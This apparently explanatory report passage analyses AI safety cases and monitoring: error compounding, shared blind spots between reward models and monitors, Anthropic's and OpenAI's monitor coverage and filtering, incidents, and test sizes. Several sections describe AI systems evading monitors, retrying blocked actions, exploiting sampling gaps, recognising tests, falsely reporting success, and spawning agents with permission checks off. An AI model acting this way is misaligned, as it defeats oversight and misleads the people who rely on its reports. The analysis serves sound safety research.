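*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can handle. The right-hand column is more relevant to a safety case, where failing half the time is rarely acceptable. In the invented deployment, if each task took 100 steps, a harmful-action rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks would allow only about one harmful action in 10 million steps.

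The formula doesn't describe real agents well because their accuracy changes during a task and they sometimes correct themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not an established law. It finds that runs tend to either go fine or go badly off course.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how such runs fail. One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

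Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the original mistake in 95 failed runs, and it typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the mistake before the final failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, we can't tell from it how often agents notice a mistake and recover. The results do suggest that many of the failures were avoidable, and Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught many of them.

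An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of steps completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time. If a check catches 90% of the mistakes and the agent redoes those steps, about 0.1% of steps stay wrong and the success rate rises to 90%. If the check shares some of the agent's blind spots and catches only half of the mistakes, the success rate is 60%.

Retrying has the opposite effect if the agent is trying to cause harm, because an agent that is allowed to keep revising a blocked action until the monitor accepts it is in the same position as the misuser with 50 attempts. A developer could reasonably allow retries after a failed software test but require an investigation after suspected sabotage.

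### Blind spots in both training and monitoring

Training can make a behaviour more common if the reward model overlooks it. A monitor built from a similar model, or from similar data, may overlook the same behaviour. With invented numbers, suppose that one of the agent's 100 harmful actions a year is of a kind that neither the reward model nor the monitor recognises, and that the monitor catches all the others. Further training then makes the recognised kinds about ten times rarer and the unrecognised kind ten times more common:

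| Harmful actions a year | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognised, and stopped by the monitor | 99 | 10 |
| Unrecognised, and missed by the monitor | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 50% |

Ten times as many harmful actions now get through, but the company would see the monitor catch only 10 a year instead of 99 and might conclude that training had made the agent much safer. Even if the company knew the new total of 20 harmful actions a year, using the old miss rate of 1% would lead it to expect a serious harm once in 500 years, when the true rate is once in ten years. Training can change both the number of harmful actions and the miss rate, so the company has to measure the miss rate again on the newly trained agent.

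Experiments support parts of this account. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied models trained on rewards from a language-model judge. The judge's consistent errors spread to the trained models, particularly when it wrongly rated a certain kind of good answer as doubtful. The judge had only a mild tendency to do this, but the trained models consistently refused to give such answers. Using several judges did not remove the problem when they shared the same error. These errors made the models too cautious, but the earlier experiments with verifiers that accepted wrong answers showed that training can also amplify errors in the dangerous direction.

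Disagreement among reward models can be a useful warning that a score is unreliable. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that all of them may respond to the same misleading feature. The models then agree on a wrong score without any warning.

The overlap could be greatest when a model monitors itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that the models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias, so developers can avoid much of it by asking for the verdict in a new conversation. The bias was weak or absent when models rated prepared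 examples from other sources. Recall measured on such examples could therefore overstate how much a model catches when it checks its own work.

Developers can also train a system against the monitor by penalising whatever the monitor flags. The system may learn to stop the harmful behaviour, or it may learn to continue it in a form the monitor doesn't recognise. Researchers have observed systems that still misbehave after such training but attract fewer flags. The number of flags falls in both cases, so a low number becomes much weaker evidence of safety. A developer can guard against this by keeping at least one monitor out of training.

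### Making safeguards fail separately

Giving monitors different information seems to be one of the most effective ways to reduce shared failures. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), twelve small models checked payments against three separate records, and false evidence in one record misled only the models that read it. A rule that required approval based on at least two records was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. The models still had a weakness that no voting rule could overcome, but adding a conventional program that compared the payment details fixed it for the attacks tested. Giving monitors different information requires independent records, which may not exist for tasks such as judging whether a research result is honest.

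Monitors can also differ in how they work. Cunningham and colleagues improved detection more by combining a probe with a separate classifier than by combining two classifiers of different sizes, even though the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data. Using only probes doesn't bring the same benefit. Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of probes on two different models were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. The probes did make fewer shared errors, but almost entirely because they were more accurate.

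The evidence that using different model families reduces shared errors is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, choosing models from different families reduced the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between those from the same company, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model.

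Adding a less accurate second monitor can therefore leave fewer harmful actions undetected than adding a more accurate one. Suppose the main monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the second monitor also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.42 with the main monitor's, both miss 4.8% of harmful actions. If it instead misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.07, both miss 4.0%. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often prefer safety techniques whose failures overlap less with those of other techniques, even if they fail more often. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many could fail under the same conditions.

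Human reviewers' errors seem to be more independent than those of models. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The values for human forecasters come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

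This independence doesn't improve recall if people review only what a monitor has flagged, just as the second stage of a cascade doesn't. In the invented deployment, one full-time reviewer who checked 10,000 unflagged tasks a year at random would see only one in 1,000 of the missed harmful actions. Checking the tasks where an error could do the most damage, such as those with administrator access, would make better use of the reviewer's time, provided the company can identify those tasks in advance.

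## Which components use up most of the risk budget?

A developer with limited staff and money has to decide which component to work on first. If the estimated risk is acceptable but too uncertain to rely on, the developer should find out which estimate adds most to the uncertainty. If the estimated risk is too high, it should find out which failures allow the most harm. Ranking components by how much they add to the uncertainty can give a completely different order from ranking them by how much harm their failures allow.

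### Which estimate is most uncertain

Sensitivity coefficients alone are a poor guide to which components use up most of the risk budget. In the invented deployment, the harmful-action rate has a coefficient of 1,000, while the chance of serious harm and the miss rate each have a coefficient of 1. The harmful-action rate's coefficient is larger only because the rate itself is much smaller. Doubling any of the three doubles the risk, so each has a coefficient of 1 on the logarithmic scale, and their contributions differ only because some are more uncertain than others.

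If the errors are independent, each estimate's share of the variance is

*c*ᵢ²*u*ᵢ² ÷ *u*(*y*)².

With the uncertainties assumed earlier, the total variance on the logarithmic scale is (ln 10)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)², or about 7.0, and it divides like this:

| Estimate | Uncertain by a factor of | Share of variance | Safety margin if the company knew it exactly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful-action rate | 10 | 76% | 3.7 |
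| Chance of serious harm | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Miss rate | 2 | 7% | 13 |

With all three estimates uncertain, the margin is 14. Measuring the miss rate perfectly would hardly change the margin, but knowing the harmful-action rate would reduce the recall the company needs from 99.93% to 99.73%. If the errors were correlated, part of the variance would come from pairs of estimates jointly, and there would be no single correct way to divide it between them.

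The table ranks the value of measurements, but a better measurement doesn't make the agent safer. It might even show that the agent attempts harm more often than the company thought. A better monitor does reduce the risk. Halving the miss rate halves the risk, even though the miss rate is at the bottom of the table.

Monitoring a random sample of tasks can estimate the harmful-action rate with fairly little reviewer time. Suppose the company checked 10% of tasks with a monitor that has high recall and a 1% false alarm rate. One full-time reviewer could go through the roughly 10,000 flags a year and would find about ten harmful actions. A count of ten would give the true rate to within a factor of about 2, which would cut the margin from 14 to 4.4. The same sampling would be nearly useless as a barrier against harmful actions, because 90% of them would go unchecked. The count would also miss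 any kind of harmful action that the monitor doesn't recognise.

Real safety arguments seem to depend heavily on the same estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes eight ways its model Claude Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. The company graded the model's lack of inclination to do such things as strong protection in three cases and moderate in five. It graded monitoring and related safeguards as moderate in five cases and weak in three. The argument therefore relies more on a low harmful-action rate than on catching harmful actions.

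METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted and nearly identical version of this argument. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about how well Anthropic's tests would reveal misaligned behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR didn't put numbers on any of this, but its main doubt was about the quantity that contributes most to the variance in the invented deployment.

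### Which failures let the most harm through

Nuclear engineers rank components with importance measures. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of total risk that involves the component failing, which is roughly how much of the risk would disappear if it never failed. Risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if the component were certain to fail. American nuclear plants commonly treat a component as significant for safety if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.5% or its risk achievement worth is above 2.

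Suppose that 1% of harmful actions get through in the invented deployment, for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of harmful actions | Fussell–Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The action never reaches the monitor | 0.5% | 50% | 100 |
| The monitor misses it | 0.3% | 30% | 100 |
| Nobody blocks it in time | 0.19% | 19% | 100 |
| A wrong setting has switched the monitor off | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

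The risk achievement worth is the same in every row, because a complete failure at any of these points would let all harmful actions through instead of 1%. By Fussell–Vesely importance, the company should work on coverage first. The setting scores low on this measure only because it is nearly always right, so the company needs to check regularly that nobody has changed it but doesn't need to improve it.

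Backups change both measures. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1%. Losing one raises the risk tenfold, whereas losing a single monitor that misses 1% would raise it a hundredfold. Each of the two has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 100%, because harm gets through only when both fail. The importances of several components can therefore add up to far more than 100%, unlike shares of a budget.

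### What Anthropic's monitors cover

No AI company has published enough data to fill in such a table, but Anthropic has described its monitoring coverage in some detail. In February, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude wrote for more than 90% of employees. The checks covered more than 10% of all actions because each one also included the earlier steps of the task. For outside customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report strange behaviour.

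By August the system was larger and more uneven. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's description of it. A "scaffold" here is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

| Traffic inside Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---:|
| Common agent scaffolds, with written reasoning | Model's output | All |
| Other tool use, with written reasoning | Model's output | 5% |
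| Tool calls that might have a large effect, common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other tool use through the programming interface | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anything the output-only monitor flags also goes to the monitor that reads prompts. This second monitor reads about half of the text from agent scaffolds at some point, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding work at all.

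Sampling at these rates can reveal repeated harmful actions but will rarely catch a single one. At 25%, the monitor has a better than even chance of reading at least one of three harmful actions. At 0.2%, the model would have to take about 350 harmful actions for the same chance. In an April update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, Anthropic argued that a model that attacked once would probably attack again. If a model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, and otherwise it attacks more than once or never.

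That figure counts the cases with no attack as successes, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If a model that averages one attack over the whole period does attack, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once. If it averages 0.1 attacks, the chance is 95%. A model that attacks is more likely than not to attack again only if its average is above about 1.3. The argument therefore works well for frequent sabotage, such as the 100 attempts a year in the invented deployment, but poorly for a model that would act only on a rare, valuable opportunity.

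The gaps also matter more if a model can predict them. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of them, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Its models didn't name these weaknesses when asked to guess, so it treats missing coverage much like a fixed reduction in recall. The invented deployment's formula does the same, which is fair as long as harmful actions are no more common in unmonitored traffic. A METR employee who attacked the system for three weeks found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi points out that this is not entirely good news. He would rather check a small random share of all traffic, so that a misbehaving model could never be sure of avoiding review.

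### Eleven months without classifiers

A wrong setting like the one in the last row of the importance table caused Anthropic's largest known gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and chat with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to figures from the August report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker the classifiers are meant to stop.

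A flag intended only for internal use caused the failure. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. If harmful requests were equally common everywhere, a working classifier with 99% recall would have to handle 13.3 billion exchanges to let through as many harmful requests as this failure did. In the invented deployment, eleven months without any safeguards would produce about 0.92 serious harms on average, which is as many as the risk target allows in 92 years.

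The actual damage seems to have been small. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This conclusion depends partly on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The small damage also reflects how rarely contractors tried to misuse the model, which a company can't count on in advance.

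Anthropic did not consider risk from these platforms in its February report. It has since raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. Importance measures could not have revealed this risk, because they can only rank components that are already in the model of the system.

Other gaps were found by accident. rud.is describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. The missing jobs drew attention to the agents. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

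Anthropic also missed the July cases in which its models got into outside computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. For most evaluations, automated monitors had read only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three cases it found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. rud.is says the incidents occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%, but this doesn't fit well with Anthropic's own account, which places them in an outside evaluator's environment.

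Since then, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Its own security tests now also include a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What happens after a flag

A flag is useful only if somebody acts on it. In February, Anthropic's monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model removed common kinds of false alarm, and another tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, rising to about 50 by April.

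Each filter can discard real cases along with false alarms. In the April update, the second stage discarded 95% of the main monitor's flags. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated sabotage in a day's traffic, four reached the end of the pipeline. The update also reports that Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage discarded them, probably because it focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Citing the August figures, thezvi reports that the second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases also discarded most of the real ones.

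Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept the environments in use for longer. Employees who must approve an agent's commands before it runs them also seem to be a weak check. Anthropic thinks they stop being careful because nearly all the commands are harmless. A majority of these employees approve code changes and simple commands automatically. The company has not tested how well its investigations of flagged behaviour would work against a misaligned model.

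OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers before people respond: probes, a model that reviews the behaviour, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation.

If each layer sees only what the previous one passed on, four layers that each pass on 95% of real cases would together pass on 81%. To stop 99% of harmful actions with full coverage, the four layers and the human response would each have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has testers try to defeat it.

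Outsiders still can't tell how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring works as a whole, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a person after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject.

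The study recommends that companies report four numbers: the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of simulated attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It adds that the simulated attacks must resemble real ones. With these figures, an outsider could estimate coverage, recall after filtering, and response, the three quantities in the requirement for the invented deployment. Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts begins to measure the second number, but if the true share were 50%, at least four of the five would still reach human review about one time in five.

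### Gaps and responses compared with classifier errors

The incidents above suggest that gaps in coverage and failures after a flag cost more than mistakes by the classifier. A rough calculation with Anthropic's sampling rates points the same way. Suppose that the monitor flags 90% of the harmful steps it reads, which is an invented figure, and that the second stage passes on 80% of them, as in the test with five transcripts. The chance that a single harmful step reaches a researcher is then as follows:

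| Traffic | Now | With perfect recall | With a perfect second stage | With full coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common agent scaffolds, all output checked | 72% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Other tool use, 5% of output checked | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 72% |

When the monitor reads only 5% of the traffic, better coverage is the only change that makes much difference, but when it reads everything, the filter after the monitor matters most. The figures understate the chance of catching an agent that takes many harmful steps, and they assume that the 80% applies to both kinds of traffic.

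Timing could matter more than any of these numbers. Offline monitoring, the kind in the table, reviews actions after they have happened, so it can only limit harm that builds up slowly, allow people to undo harm that is reversible, or reveal a problem before the agent tries again. Anthropic expects that most routes to a catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, but lesser harms can happen much faster.

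Misuse classifiers on a public chat service, by contrast, typically screen every exchange and block automatically, so coverage and response are close to perfect while the system is working. Apart from outages like the one on the contractor platforms, almost all losses then come from classifier errors.

The evidence on internal monitoring is also biased towards gaps in coverage, which are easier to find than monitors' mistakes. An engineer can find a missing monitor, such as the one on contractor traffic, by checking the settings, without knowing of any harm. But a harmful action that a monitor classified as harmless usually leaves no sign, and someone would have to recheck the same traffic with a better monitor to find it. Many such misses could therefore go unnoticed.

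A capable adversary could reverse the ranking, making recall matter more than coverage and response. Anthropic concedes that its monitor's recall would be very low against a model that knew certain attack strategies. With recall near zero, even full coverage and instant response would achieve almost nothing. So the case for putting coverage and response first is fairly strong for accidents and careless behaviour, which make up most known incidents, but much weaker for deliberate evasion.

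## Can testing show that a component is accurate enough?

Measured recall is better evidence of a component's accuracy when there are more test cases and they more closely resemble the harmful actions the system would attempt in use. Statistical methods can show how many cases are needed, but it is much harder to establish how closely they resemble those actions.

### How many tests a claim needs

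A monitor with a miss rate of *p* catches *n* randomly chosen harmful cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most *p*, the developer needs enough cases that a monitor at this limit would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3 ÷ *p*.

The same formula gives the number of tasks an agent must complete without attempting anything harmful.

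| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Miss rate at most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate at most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Recall at least 99.67% | about 895 | about 1,420 |
| Harmful-action rate at most 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |
| Harmful-action rate at most 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 47 million |

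The invented deployment has to stop 99% of harmful actions. If coverage, recall and response are equally reliable, each must succeed about 99.67% of the time. Testing the three steps separately would take about 2,700 cases in total without a failure, while testing the whole chain at once would take 299. To test the whole chain, the developer would plant harmful actions in the agent's work and check that the safeguards block each one in time. The developer would have to plant them at random across everything the agent does, including work that no monitor covers, because otherwise the test wouldn't measure coverage.

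A monitor has to be much better than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a monitor can miss only about 1 case in 2,800. A developer who wants to allow one miss has to plan for 473 cases from the start, because extending a failed test until the monitor passes makes a bad monitor more likely to pass. Testing many monitors also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If a company tests 20 monitors that all miss slightly more than 1% of cases, each on a fresh set of 299, the chance that at least one passes is more than 60%.

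The cases also have to differ from each other. Suppose 900 test cases consist of 30 variations on each of 30 scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. They carry about as much information as 132 unrelated cases. With no misses, they would support an upper limit of about 2.2% on the miss rate, compared with 0.33% for 900 unrelated cases.

Tests of the harmful-action rate need far more cases. The invented deployment completes 300,000 tasks in only about 11 days, but somebody has to establish that none of them was harmful. If a monitor with 80% recall does the checking, the agent must complete about 375,000 tasks without a flag. If the monitor never recognises some kind of harm, no number of tasks can rule that kind out.

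### The limits of testing for very rare failures

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could show that aircraft software meets its required failure rates. By the formula above, showing that software fails at most once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

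Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who starts with no particular view of a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it about even odds of running for another 1,000. Even odds of lasting a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. They also considered other evidence, such as good development methods and mathematical proof, and doubted that it could fill so large a gap.

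AI developers can test faster, because they can run thousands of copies of an agent and most tasks take far less than a year. If the agent in the invented deployment attempted harm only once in 10 million tasks, the company would meet its risk target without any monitor. Showing this would take 30 million tasks without an attempt, or three years of the deployment's work. More copies could do the work faster, but the result would apply only to that version of the agent, so the company would have to start again after any update that might change its behaviour.

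Evidence from other sources can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose tests of a very similar monitor have made the developer 90% sure that the new one misses at most 0.1% of cases. The most pessimistic assumption compatible with this is that there is a 10% chance that the miss rate is just over 1%. Even under that assumption, 83 cases without a miss are enough for the developer to be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 1%.

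If the developer was only 50% sure beforehand, the same calculation requires 326 cases, more than the standard method's 299. The standard method limits how often a bad monitor would pass the test, while the calculation with prior evidence gives the probability that this particular monitor is good.

A test that is far too small also adds little when combined with prior evidence. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its agent never attempts harm, and thinks that if it does, the rate is just over 1 in 10 million. After 300,000 tasks with no attempted harm, the company should be 90.3% sure. Almost all of its confidence still comes from what it believed before the test, so a reviewer would have to examine the reasons for that belief.

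### What monitors have achieved in tests

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response. The examples included insecure code, agreement with a user's wrong answer, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is judged. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

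Monitors that missed less usually raised more false alarms. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. A 58% rate would mean 5.8 million false alarms a year in the invented deployment. Miss rates also differed widely between kinds of misbehaviour, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the violations of safety rules and permissions but 33% of the cases in which a model gave in to a misleading hint or bias.

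Simple detectors can beat language models. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. False success occurred in 616 of 9,876 recorded customer-service tasks.

Five language models judged a sample of these records under several sets of instructions. The best AUROC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, even though some judges received the full task specification. A detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. Reviewing the 10% of records that the detector ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. The judges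 seemed to accept confident language as proof that the work was done. Advani recommends using the detector only to choose what to review, and suggests checking the state of the system directly when the stakes are high.

Here is how such results compare with what the invented deployment needs from its monitor. The cyber misuse probe is the one Alfano and colleagues tested, set at its looser threshold.

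| Detector | What it looked for | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate compared with the 0.33% limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, quoting evidence | Misbehaviour of several kinds | 7% | 58% | 21 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, quoting evidence | Misbehaviour of several kinds | 13% | 53% | 39 times |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Harmful cyber requests | 21% | 5.7% | 64 times |
| Word-frequency detector | False success | 28% | about 5% | 84 times |

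The gap is large, but part of it is due to the choice of tests and monitors. Yang and colleagues mostly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and newer or more expensive ones could do better. The probe also raises far fewer false alarms on ordinary coding work. Other published results for misuse classifiers don't include a miss rate. For instance, red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, which is a measure of how hard it is to evade, but converting that into a miss rate would require knowing how attackers would behave.

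Some of these tests would also be too small to support the claim even if a monitor made no mistakes. A perfect score on all 1,505 harmful cases in AutoMonitor-Bench would show that the miss rate is below about 0.2%, which is enough. A perfect score on its 438 cases of specification gaming would only show that the rate is below 0.7%. Advani tested the judges on a sample with about 95 false successes, which is too few to show a miss rate below 3%.

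### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Calibration methods use labelled cases to choose a monitor's threshold so that the miss rate stays below a set limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies such a method to monitors that read a model's output as the model writes it. A separate model scores the safety of the text at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold.

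Suppose the developer has *n* harmful cases and will accept a miss rate of ε. It tries different thresholds on these cases and picks the lowest one for which

(number of misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a miss. With 999 harmful cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may therefore miss up to nine of them. The smallest usable set, with no misses, has 99 cases for a 1% limit and 298 for 99.67% recall.

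These numbers are about a third of those for failure-free tests because the guarantee is weaker. It keeps the miss rate below the limit only on average across the sets of cases a developer might draw, so the miss rate can exceed the limit for the one set the developer has. With 99 cases and no misses, there could be a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%.

A stricter version calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If that threshold misses none of the cases, the calculation is the same as before, so 95% confidence requires 299 cases for a 1% limit and 895 for 99.67% recall.

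Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions of the monitor on flagging wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Miss rates stayed within the chosen limits. But when the limits were low, the monitors raised many false alarms, especially on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems.

The guarantee covers only misses, so a monitor that flags everything would meet it. In other experiments, the researchers limited false alarms and measured how many harmful outputs the monitors caught. On one dataset, a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all of them. On conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, monitors that relied on the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80%. Calibration can find the best threshold for a score but can't add information the score lacks.

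Both guarantees require the calibration cases and the cases in use to be random draws from the same distribution. The formula for failure-free tests has the same requirement for its test cases. Developers of a new agent can rarely meet it, because they have few real harmful actions to draw from and must invent or collect the rest.

### When test cases differ from real ones

A small share of unfamiliar cases can invalidate a good test result. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of familiar harmful actions and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the test cases are unfamiliar, its miss rate in the test is about 0.3%, which meets the invented deployment's limit. If 10% of the harmful actions in use are unfamiliar, its miss rate is 2.1%, more than six times the limit. The company could correct for this by weighting the test results if it knew the true mix. But it can't weight results for kinds of harm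 that nobody thought to include in the test, and those matter most here.

Measurements suggest that performance often drops this sharply. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, which cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero but raised its miss rate on specification gaming in programming tasks from 49% to 86%. When they trained on all the kinds of misbehaviour they had collected, the model still missed 70% of the specification gaming. Advani's detector lost much of its advantage when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, with an AUROC of at most 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83, recovering some of the lost performance.

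The agents also change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening in newer models, some faster than they expected. A company therefore can't assume that recall measured on one model's behaviour will apply to its successor.

Invented cases can be unrealistic in ways that make them easier or harder to detect. To get clear examples of specification gaming, Yang and colleagues added prompts such as an offer of a bonus for finishing the task that day. They kept only examples that reviewers could confidently label as gaming rather than incompetence, a choice they describe as favouring verifiability over naturalness. This selection makes the labels more trustworthy, but real misbehaviour is often ambiguous, and a monitor may do worse on it.

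One way to look for such differences is to train a classifier to tell test cases from real ones. If it can, the two sets don't come from the same distribution. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B and could use them to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. A developer could run the same check on its own test set, though failing to find a difference wouldn't prove that none exists.

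### Models that suspect a test

The probes' success also means that the model has information it could use to recognise a test. Newer models seem to be better at this. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most for estimates of the harmful-action rate. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the tasks on which it suspects nothing show how it behaves in use. Suppose it suspects a test on 80% of tasks. Then only 60,000 of 300,000 tasks without a harmful action would count, and they would support a limit of only about 1 in 20,000 on the harmful-action rate when the model suspects nothing. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 1.5 million tasks without a harmful action.

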